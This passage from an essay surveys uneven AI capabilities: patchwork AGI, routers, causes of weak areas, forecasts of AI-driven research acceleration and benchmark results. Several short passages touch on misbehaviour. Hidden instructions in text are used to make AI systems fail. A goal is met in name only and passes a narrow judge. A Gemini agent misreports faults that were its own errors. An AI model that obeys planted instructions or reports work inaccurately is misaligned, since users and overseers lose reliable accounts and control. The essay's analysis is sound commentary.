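Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of AI agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI itself. In their hypothetical example, a coordinating agent has to produce a financial report. It sends one agent to search for news and company filings, has another extract the revenue and income figures, passes these to a third that can run code to analyze trends, and then combines the results. The network can write the report,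 although no agent in it could do so alone. The paper presents patchwork AGI as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider networks in which people supply a missing skill. If people did only narrow, specialized jobs while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work, they would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. Coey's toy model helps explain why anyone would build such a hybrid. It treats output as the product of the skill levels on all the tasks, so one weak step lowers the total output. An AI with skill levels of 10, 10 and 0.1 produces 10 units. If a person with a skill level of 1 takes over the last step, the output is 100.

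Pooling AI systems helps only if their weak areas differ, and some evidence suggests they don't differ much. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Their profiles differ in overall level but have broadly the same shape. Language and knowledge of facts and concepts are among the strongest dimensions, while planning actions and understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight are among the weakest. The systems are weak in these areas compared with their other abilities, not necessarily compared with people. But if all the systems are below human level in an area, using the best one for that area still won't reach human level.

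On individual test questions, models complement one another to a moderate degree. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. The best single model for each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Always picking the model most likely to succeed on each question would raise this to 88.8%. The gain was about eight points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, but even perfect choices would have solved only 49% of its tasks. Most of the team works at Martian, a company known for software that chooses between models, so the team has an interest in finding large gains. However, it did correct for the effect of luck when picking whichever model scored best in a few runs, which inflated the uncorrected accuracy by up to 8.7%.

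#### Choosing the right system

A group reaches its full potential only if something assigns each task to the right member. Programs called routers do this for language models by reading a question and predicting which model will answer it correctly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best setups scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect router. The five leading methods worked in quite different ways, but their scores differed by only about 0.2 points on average.

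Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall and very little about which model will succeed on a particular question. On their own benchmark, the 14% of questions that few models could answer accounted for 65% of the shortfall relative to a perfect chooser. Ten times as much training data, together with larger and better-trained software for representing the questions, improved accuracy by just 1.24 points on average. Chance explains little of the shortfall, since about 93% of it remained when the team based its labels on ten answers per question instead of one.

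Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *LLMRouterBench*, that no model led in every domain. On the 410 questions that at most three of 20 small models could answer, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. In its review of that benchmark, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that the best routers scored a few points above the best single model, and that a perfect router would score roughly twenty points above those routers.

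These results are less damaging to coverage by a group than they sound, because the perfect chooser in these studies picks a model for each question, whereas coverage is about levels of performance on whole tasks. For coverage, it may be enough to know that one model is best at mathematics and another at writing code. Li and colleagues found that the leading routers came close to a chooser that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the best score on that dataset, so routers are already fairly good at this coarser choice. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a test in which each of five groups of questions had a designated specialist. A simple router that copied the choices for similar questions captured a little over half of the available gain, while a chooser that knew which specialist belonged to which group captured all of it.

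A group can let every system try and then pick the best answer, instead of predicting which system will be right. Suppose each of 21 models has only a 2% chance of solving a problem, each tries ten times, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of the 210 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²¹⁰, or 98.6%, so the group would have almost complete coverage even though each attempt nearly always fails. But someone has to recognize the correct answer among the 210. Fowler and colleagues report a much larger gain, an 82% reduction in errors, when they count the best of several attempts, and note that this assumes a perfect judge that costs nothing.

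An automatic check can often judge work in mathematics and code, but judging a legal strategy or a difficult conversation may be as hard as doing the work. Tao also warned that the wrong combination of people and tools can achieve the stated goal in name only, with several unwanted side effects. A judge that checks only the stated goal would accept such a result, so the group would appear to cover a task it had failed.

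## Why capabilities grow unevenly and what closes the gaps

Whether a weak area will ever reach the human level depends on what causes the weakness. *2025 LLM Year in Review* attributes unevenness to the different pressures that shaped each kind of intelligence. Evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while developers shape language models to imitate human text, earn rewards on mathematical puzzles and win votes from users comparing chatbots. Karpathy likens this to summoning ghosts rather than growing animals, and thinks nobody should be surprised that the results are so unlike us. These pressures explain unevenness in general, but particular weak areas have more specific causes, some of which are much easier to remove than others.

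### What the training text leaves out

A language model's training begins with predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model can learn only what that writing contains or implies. Romero points out in The Algorithmic Bridge that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it can't put it into words. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading instructions, and a model that has read all the instructions has the same problem.

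Much of the missing knowledge is ordinary. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research center's finances at Georgetown University. The job involves several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date. It also requires knowing whom to ask for an exception and staying on good terms with them. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model's context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. Most of what the finance job requires isn't written down, so it can't be given to a model this way.

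Someone could record much of this knowledge and give it to a model. Toner expects that a system built this way for Georgetown would be a one-off, so other institutions would have to repeat the work. The gap is therefore expensive to close and may stay open for a long time in small workplaces. But new employees learn this knowledge on the job rather than from books, and current models are bad at learning on the job for a separate reason.

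### How the input is encoded

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. A word such as "strawberry" may reach the model as two or three numbers that don't show its spelling. To count the r's, the model must have learned which letters each token contains. This helps explain why systems that could write a good sonnet miscounted letters, as in Romero's example of the h's in "honeycomb".

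This cause is easy to work around. A model that can write code can count letters with a one-line program, regardless of how its input is represented. Developers could also feed in text letter by letter, but the input would then be several times longer and take more computation to process.

### Training with verifiable rewards

Karpathy writes that until early 2025, the leading labs trained language models first to predict text, then on examples of good answers, and finally using people's ratings of the model's answers. In 2025 they added a long fourth stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct results. Because intermediate steps and ways of recovering from mistakes lead to more rewards, the model develops them without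 anyone having to show it how to reason.

The two training stages that came after text prediction had been short. Developers could run this new stage for much longer because automatic checks are harder to fool than human raters. Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to this stage, since models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer.

The method suits some tasks far better than others. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, lists three conditions for a task that an AI can practice: the AI must be able to start over, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. A mathematics problem with a known answer meets all three, but a company's strategy meets none, because the company can't return to its starting point, the results take years, and no program can tell how much of them the strategy caused. Toner gives the example of a parent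 choosing summer camps, who has to weigh dates, reviews and where the children's friends are going. This isn't intellectually taxing, but a program that scores the plan would be hard to write.

When a task has no automatic check, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over. Karpathy expects these tasks to lag, such as creative work, strategic work and tasks that require common sense. He says early computers were also uneven, but they favored tasks that a programmer could specify exactly, such as bookkeeping.

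Verifiable rewards also make test scores harder to interpret. Most benchmarks are sets of tasks with automatic checks, so developers can train on similar tasks. Karpathy says that lab teams inevitably build practice environments close to the benchmarks and "grow jaggies to cover them". A much better score may therefore reflect a narrow new strength instead of a broader ability. Romero likewise argues that greater ability in mathematics doesn't mean that general ability has grown.

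Developers can weaken this cause by finding ways to check more kinds of work, but they can't make the results of a business strategy arrive sooner. People face the same delay, though, and some still become good strategists after seeing only a few strategies succeed or fail. So slow feedback doesn't make the skill impossible to learn in principle, but a method that needs thousands of scored attempts can't learn it.

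### No lasting memory of new experience

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. Developers normally freeze the weights before releasing the model. A released model can use whatever is in its context window, including notes from earlier sessions, but a month of use doesn't change its weights. Mollick chose this weakness as the main example of a gap that might last.

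Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that opinion was divided in 2025 over how hard it would be to give AI continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

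In a 2026 debate, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten still took it for granted that developers freeze the weights. One reader thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because a company that wanted a model to learn on the job would need its own copy and would have to start over when the developer released a better model a few months later. Another argued that to replace a person, an AI would have to learn from few examples as well as remember them. If a person learns a task from five to ten demonstrations and an AI needs a hundred times as many, someone would have to show the AI the task 500 to 1,000 times, and few employers would bother.

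### Little data on physical action

The internet holds vast amounts of text but very few records of what people do and feel with their hands. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work, and builds different ones. Automated laboratories already handle some materials research, where a robot can mix powders or liquids and measure the result, but his kind of tinkering is much harder to automate.

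The shortage can also weaken abilities that look purely cognitive. A senior scientist once advised Toner's husband on his experiments. The scientist could have given the advice over a video call, so by a common definition it was a cognitive task. But the advice drew on 40 or 50 years of laboratory work, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience doing as well.

Robots can collect the missing data, though more slowly than software collects text. In a November 2026 podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Erdil, who wrote the 2024 article on Moravec's paradox, is now a researcher at Google DeepMind and expects slower progress than many of his colleagues do.

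### What developers choose to improve

Even when two tasks are equally easy to check, AI can improve faster at one if developers create practice problems only for that one. Notes on a 2026 talk by Karpathy, published by MarketNews, list two axes of jaggedness, or uneven capability: verifiability and "training attention". Companies have more reason to give attention to programming, which customers pay for, than to advice on choosing summer camps.

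In principle, this is the simplest cause to remove, since a lab can decide to work on a neglected ability. But researchers, computing power and training time are limited, so extra work on one ability may mean less on another.

### Training effort as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. Training consists of many small steps. Each step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing at its training objective. The same change may improve one ability a lot and another hardly at all. The model's main quantities are:

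- The effort share *E*ᵢ(*t*) is the size of step *t*'s effect on ability *i*, divided by the total size of its effects on all the abilities. The shares add up to 1. Shu and Wei call this effort "optimization energy".
- The budget *B* is the combined size of all the steps. The effort an ability receives over the whole of training is its share of each step, weighted by the size of the step.
- The gain *G*ᵢ is the level of ability *i* at the end of training minus its level at the start.
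- Jaggedness *J* is the variance of the gains. For *m* abilities with an average gain of *Ḡ*, *J* = (1/*m*) Σ (*G*ᵢ − *Ḡ*)².
- The coupling *κ*ᵢⱼ runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if changes that improve ability *j* also tend to improve ability *i*, and negative if they tend to harm it.

Suppose training raises one ability by 9 points and another by 1. The average gain is 5 and *J* is 16. If both rise by 5 points, *J* is zero.

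An ability improves slowly when the training objective barely rewards it. Shu and Wei split the loss into a main part, which rewards short-range prediction, and a second part, which rewards long-range consistency but has a small weight *ε*. If the main part does nothing for an ability and *ε* is 0.01, the ability improves at about a hundredth of the speed it would if the second part had a weight of 1. Positive coupling between abilities reduces this slowdown, because training one also improves the other. Capabilities are most uneven when training effort is concentrated on a few abilities and the coupling is weak or negative.

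According to the model, scaling alone may not remove jaggedness. A larger AI system trained on more data, but with the same narrow objective, should improve broadly and remain uneven. Adding an explicit objective for a neglected ability should help that ability develop faster. Shu and Wei conclude that some lasting gaps may be due to "systematic underallocation rather than intrinsic impossibility".

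That prediction offers little support for a permanent gap. If an ability always gets 1% of the effort and the total budget grows a hundredfold, that ability will get as much effort as all the abilities together got before. As with the growing star, the profile could remain very uneven while even its weakest part passed the human level. The gap would last only if the ability's share shrank toward zero or extra effort stopped helping.

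The model has serious limits. Shu and Wei report no experiments, and they acknowledge there is no single correct way to list the abilities or measure the effort. Their approximation can also miss abilities that appear late or depend on combinations of others. *J* compares gains with one another, so it doesn't show whether an ability is above or below the human level.

The main result, that concentrated effort produces uneven gains, is also partly circular. The paper defines an ability's share of effort by how much each step changes that ability, so within a single step the ability with the largest share automatically changes most. Over many steps, the result can fail. For example, if ability A gets one unit of effort when each unit adds two points, and ability B gets two units when each adds one, both gain two points. *J* is then zero, even though B received twice the effort. The paper's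 assumptions allow this case, but its proof doesn't cover it.

Its predictions are more useful because researchers could test them. It predicts that the concentration of effort early in training should forecast later jaggedness better than model size does. It also predicts that penalizing concentrated effort should improve the weak abilities, while possibly weakening the strong ones somewhat.

### Weaknesses that hold everything else back

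Developers tend to focus on problems that are holding back other progress. Mollick calls such a problem a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on one technical or social problem. Mollick thinks this focus is why AI improved so quickly at mathematics once weakness there had become an obvious barrier.

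Mollick's main example is image generation. In 2021, the request "otter on a plane using wifi" produced a very poor picture. In late 2025, Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw otter scientists explaining that same test at a whiteboard, with readable words and no major misspellings. The improvement also helped with work that doesn't look like drawing, such as making presentations. For more than a year, AI models had been able to read a book and summarize it accurately, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were rather dull. Once image generation was good enough, Google's NotebookLM could produce each slide as a single image in whatever style the user wanted. Users couldn't yet edit the slides, so some of the gap remained.

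A single weakness of this kind can keep AI from doing a job and make it look as if AI never will. But gaps won't all get the same attention. A weakness that holds up nothing valuable may never become a reverse salient, yet coverage requires closing that gap too.

A model that programs well can also get around a weakness by writing a tool for what it does badly, such as counting letters. A year after Mollick's essay, the programmer Simon Willison published an article titled *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*. If that's right, programming is a good way to make pictures after all.

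Tools help a model only if it detects that it needs them. Toner describes an experiment in which AI agents ran online shops. Google's Gemini wrote a blog post reporting technical faults, including a publish button that didn't respond. Only one of the faults was real. In the other cases, Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place and hadn't detected its mistake.

### Using AI to do AI research

AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, which current models do well. If these strengths speed up the research, they could help close gaps that a simple tool can't. A method for learning from fewer examples, for instance, would help wherever training data is scarce.

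AI has already begun to do some AI research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Between January and August, its researchers increasingly used agents at every stage of their work, but the agents still did little high-level planning.

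METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, studied the effect at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic had removed the analysis of specific bottlenecks from the public report. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

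The estimate led several forecasters to revise their views. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the most bullish forecaster in their group, the AI Futures Project, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

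They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. That standard is much higher than matching the average adult on each task, but it excludes physical work, and "virtually all" allows a few gaps.

Erdil's forecast from the same month is slower, with about a 20% chance that a burst of self-improvement will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The disagreement is about what better software can achieve with fixed computing power and real-world data. Erdil sees too little evidence that AI could improve itself many times over without more of both. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a burst before 2029 above 50%, and expects limitations such as needing too much data to "melt away" once AI has taken over AI research.

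Tadepalli (2026) explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* why METR's estimate can't settle this. The estimate concerns the automation of AI research, and people who expect slower progress usually accept that AI may become superhuman at that. They doubt that this would be enough to produce other abilities, which they think depend on things outside AI research, such as data that someone has to collect in other fields. Tadepalli finds this view plausible but isn't sure of it.

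How to close a gap therefore depends on whether the system lacks a method or data. Researchers can look for a better way for a system to store memories using only computers, but to learn how Georgetown's finance office works, they need data from the office itself. A system that learned as quickly as a new employee would need far less of that data.

Patel has long stressed the abilities that AI is missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that AI lacked the capabilities to be broadly valuable, and that this was why companies weren't using it more widely. He then expected AGI in the next decade or two. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from November 2026, he still maintains that weak basic learning abilities make models less productive, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

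### The small remainder

Even if AI closes most gaps, the last few can hold up a whole job. Mollick cites a study that used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to redo medical reviews by Cochrane, an organization whose reviews combine the results of many studies. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, read papers, extracted the data and ran the statistics. In two days it reproduced and updated 12 reviews, about 12 years of work for people, and was more accurate than the human reviewers.

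The AI couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick concludes that the process still needed a human expert for such cases.

Even a small share of work left to humans can take up most of the time. Suppose the human part amounted to 1% of the original 12 years. That is about six weeks, far longer than the two days the AI needed for everything else. Making the AI ten times faster would save less than two days. OpenAI expects a similar effect in its own work, where tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they make up more of researchers' work.

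This is a good argument against sudden full automation, but a weaker one for permanent gaps. Opening files and sending email are matters of access, and software can do both. Mollick's other bottlenecks include clinical trials, which have to recruit patients and wait for results, and the rule that people at the US drug regulator must review applications. These would slow down a perfect AI too, so they aren't gaps in its ability. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan similarly argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

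Toner's broader case for lasting jaggedness includes work that is hard to check, context that nobody has written down, tasks tied to the physical world, and opponents. A research team can use AI where everyone wants it to succeed, but a system on the open web or in a military operation faces people who are trying to make it fail, for example by hiding instructions in the text it reads. AI models have become harder to trick in this way, but attackers also adapt, so the weakness could return after developers fix it.

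Toner doesn't treat any of these as a permanent barrier, but she expects large differences in when abilities arrive and how intensively people can use them. She also allows that automated AI research might fill in the gaps, as some people expect.

### Whether the missing abilities need a new training method

Some researchers think today's language models can't acquire the missing abilities, however much developers train them. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, says the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models. It says the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

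Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues more specifically that a system that learned by imitation can't become a continual learner through more reinforcement learning, because it lacks the right design from the start. One of Alexander's readers replied that verifiable rewards already take models beyond imitation. But that learning also stops when developers freeze the weights, so the reply doesn't show that a released model could learn continually. In the comments on Byrnes's post *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, someone who had modeled parts of the brain suggested a compromise in which AGI would be a language model with some extra components.

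Sceptics also doubt that developers can keep scaling. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. If Ord is right, repeating the approach of 2025 won't close the gaps, but his calculation doesn't rule out more efficient methods.

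Alexander replies that even if AGI needs a new method, that method could come soon. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *n* years has an even chance of lasting *n* more. If the last breakthrough came *n* years ago, one common form of the rule gives a chance of *s* / (*n* + *s*) that the next comes within *s* years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before the essay, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. The chance of an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, reaches 25% after about five years.

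The rule leaves out everything specific to the field, and an equally important advance might not supply the missing ability. But neither objection defeats Alexander's main point, which is that needing a new method doesn't by itself put AGI far in the future.

### Which causes are removable

| Cause | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How input is encoded | Removable | Models can use programs to count letters, and developers can change the encoding. |
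| Developers' choices | Removable, at a cost | Labs can work on neglected abilities, as they did with images. |
| What the training text leaves out | Partly removable | People can record some of the missing knowledge, but not all tacit skill. |
| Reliance on verifiable rewards | Unresolved | Nobody knows how far skills will spread to tasks without automatic checks. |
| No lasting memory | Unresolved | Researchers disagree about whether current models can be adapted or need a new design. |
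| Little data on physical action | Unresolved | Robots can collect data, but how much they need depends on how efficiently they learn. |

Nobody has shown that any of these causes is permanent. All six are facts about how developers build and train current systems, so a proof that some gap must remain would need a more general premise.

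## What measurements show about the weak areas

For the geometric argument, it matters both whether performance in a weak area is improving and whether it has passed the human baseline. Many measurements show only whether it is improving, because they don't include a human score.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues reduce a whole capability profile to one number, the jaggedness index. They take each score in human standard deviations, as in the earlier Gemini example, and clip it, meaning that any value beyond a chosen limit becomes the limit:

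*z*ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ))

The model's score on task *i* is *x*ᵢ, the human average is *μ*ᵢ, the human standard deviation is *σ*ᵢ, and the limit *C* is 3 in their example. A model 50 standard deviations above people at arithmetic therefore counts as 3 above. Clipping stops one enormous strength from swamping every other task. The index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all *N* tasks:

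*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²)

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles give an index of 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 2.29 and 0.47 give 0.91. The index fell because the newer model gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles, which put it above the human average there, and only 0.3 in mathematics. Two tasks only illustrate the method, and Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models on a full list of tasks to later research.

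The index can't show whether a model has coverage. A model that scores −2 on every task has an index of zero but is below the human average on all of them. A model that scores 0.1 on one task and 2.9 on another has an index of 1.4 and is above the human average on both.

Clipping can also reverse the index's trend. Suppose a model starts at 3 on one task and −1 on another, and its successor reaches 50 and 0.5. The index falls from 2 to 1.25 with clipping but rises from 2 to 24.75 without it, so the same progress can make AI look either less or more uneven. The weak area passes the human average either way. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human standard such as the 99th percentile, about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

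### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, with a well-educated adult as the baseline. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

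| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved, including some of the weakest. Reasoning, hearing and vision all started at zero and were among the five that gained most. But only two abilities, mathematics and reading and writing, reached full marks, so GPT-5 was still below the baseline on the other eight. Speed didn't improve, and neither did retrieval, which includes avoiding made-up answers.

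Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The tests include recalling the gist of a story or film, repeating a short sequence after a delay, and following a user's preferences over time without reminders. A model with frozen weights would be expected to do badly on these. This result supports the idea of a lasting gap more than any other in the table, because the score stayed at zero through two years of rapid progress in other areas.

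The result also dates from 2025. The Hendrycks and colleagues project website lists scores for the same two models and no later ones. People have to do the scoring by hand because the framework specifies tasks but doesn't include an automatic test. The total of 57% also depends on weighting every ability equally, and other ways of combining the ten scores would produce very different totals.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

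By late 2026, leading models rarely failed simple questions on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from the leading providers on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants on one task.

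The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they succeeded on every family. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Some smaller, faster models did far worse. The gap between a model's success rate given four tries and its consistent success rate ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

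The best models therefore have the abilities that these questions require but don't use them reliably. Whether this puts them below the human baseline depends on how consistent people are, since people also misread questions and miscount objects. Someone with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four in a row right only 89% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. A fair comparison would hold people to the same standard of consistency, which is stricter than "easy for people."

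Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. Vision was also one of GPT-5's weaker abilities in the ten-part framework, and the satellite-imagery study found that models were least consistent on mapping questions. Three quite different tests thus found the same weak area. Performance there has clearly improved, though, as Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

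### The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

In December 2025, Romero used the second and third versions of ARC-AGI as examples of what AI was bad at. A year later, AI had made large gains on both.

| Version | What it tests | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Working out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 91% (contest winner, 2026) |
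| ARC-AGI-3 | Exploring unfamiliar games with no instructions or stated goal | Below 1% (two leading models, spring 2026) | 81% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |

People average 64.2% on the first version, the one in the Gemini example. On the second version, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the contest whose results came out on December 4. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% of the private puzzles. The system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

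Whether a score of 91.25% passes the human baseline depends on whether that baseline is typical performance or what people can solve between them. A year earlier, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes that score as well above human level, a comparison with typical performance. But the test's designers also established that people can solve every puzzle without special training, and 91.25% falls short of that.

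#### How the third version fell

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. That summer, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Romero called this score scandalous and found it incredible both for how good and for how bad it was. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next major model scored 62.7%. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%.

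These scores all come from, or are reported alongside results from, a standard setup in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. At a lower setting, it scored 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal reports similar differences for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

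Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, which makes results obtained with it a poor basis for comparing companies. The adapter is less of a problem when comparing the model with people, because they also remember what they were thinking a move ago. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, and on average it used about half as many. At least with the adapter, AI performance on this test went from what looked like almost total weakness in spring to above the typical human level by autumn.

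The same model gained 36 points in the setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning, so much of what looked like weak reasoning was a failure to retain information. Ordinary software may fix part of this. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 contest with a method that stores everything a model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code. But keeping track of one game is easier than forming lasting memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can remember in June what a client asked for in January, as an employee must.

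ARC Prize warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, because its games are closed and always respond to the same moves in the same way, so they don't capture the complexity of the real world. It is working on a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### Robots and office work

Physical skill, the oldest weak area in this debate, has also begun to improve. RoboDojo is a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In a statement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model also did better than most AI systems built specifically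 to control robots. In Anthropic's demonstration, the model controlled real robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube.

Performance in this weak area rose quickly, but the scores don't show how people would do on the same test. A simulation that relies on camera images also leaves out touch, which matters in a machine shop like the one Toner described.

The same problem affects tests of office work. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists scores for Fable 5.2 of 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 89.3% on a test of operating a computer. The best AutomationBench score it lists is 53.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The tests differ in difficulty, and an office worker might also do much better on the computer test. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of the unevenness comes from the model and how much from the tests.

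A new model can also be worse than its predecessor at something. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants, a problem that had seemed solved. This is one commentator's judgment, supported by users' reactions rather than a test. If he is right, the assumption that AI never gets worse at any task holds for the best AI available for each task, since people can keep using the older model, but not for every new model. A single system that does everything may therefore take longer to arrive.

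### Do the scores rise together?

The chance that AI will cover a long list of tasks depends heavily on whether its abilities improve together. Psychologists study this in people with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions behind many test scores. A dimension that explains much of why the scores rise and fall together is called a general factor.

The same method works for AI models. Researchers collect many models' scores on many tests and fit an equation such as

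*x*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*g*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

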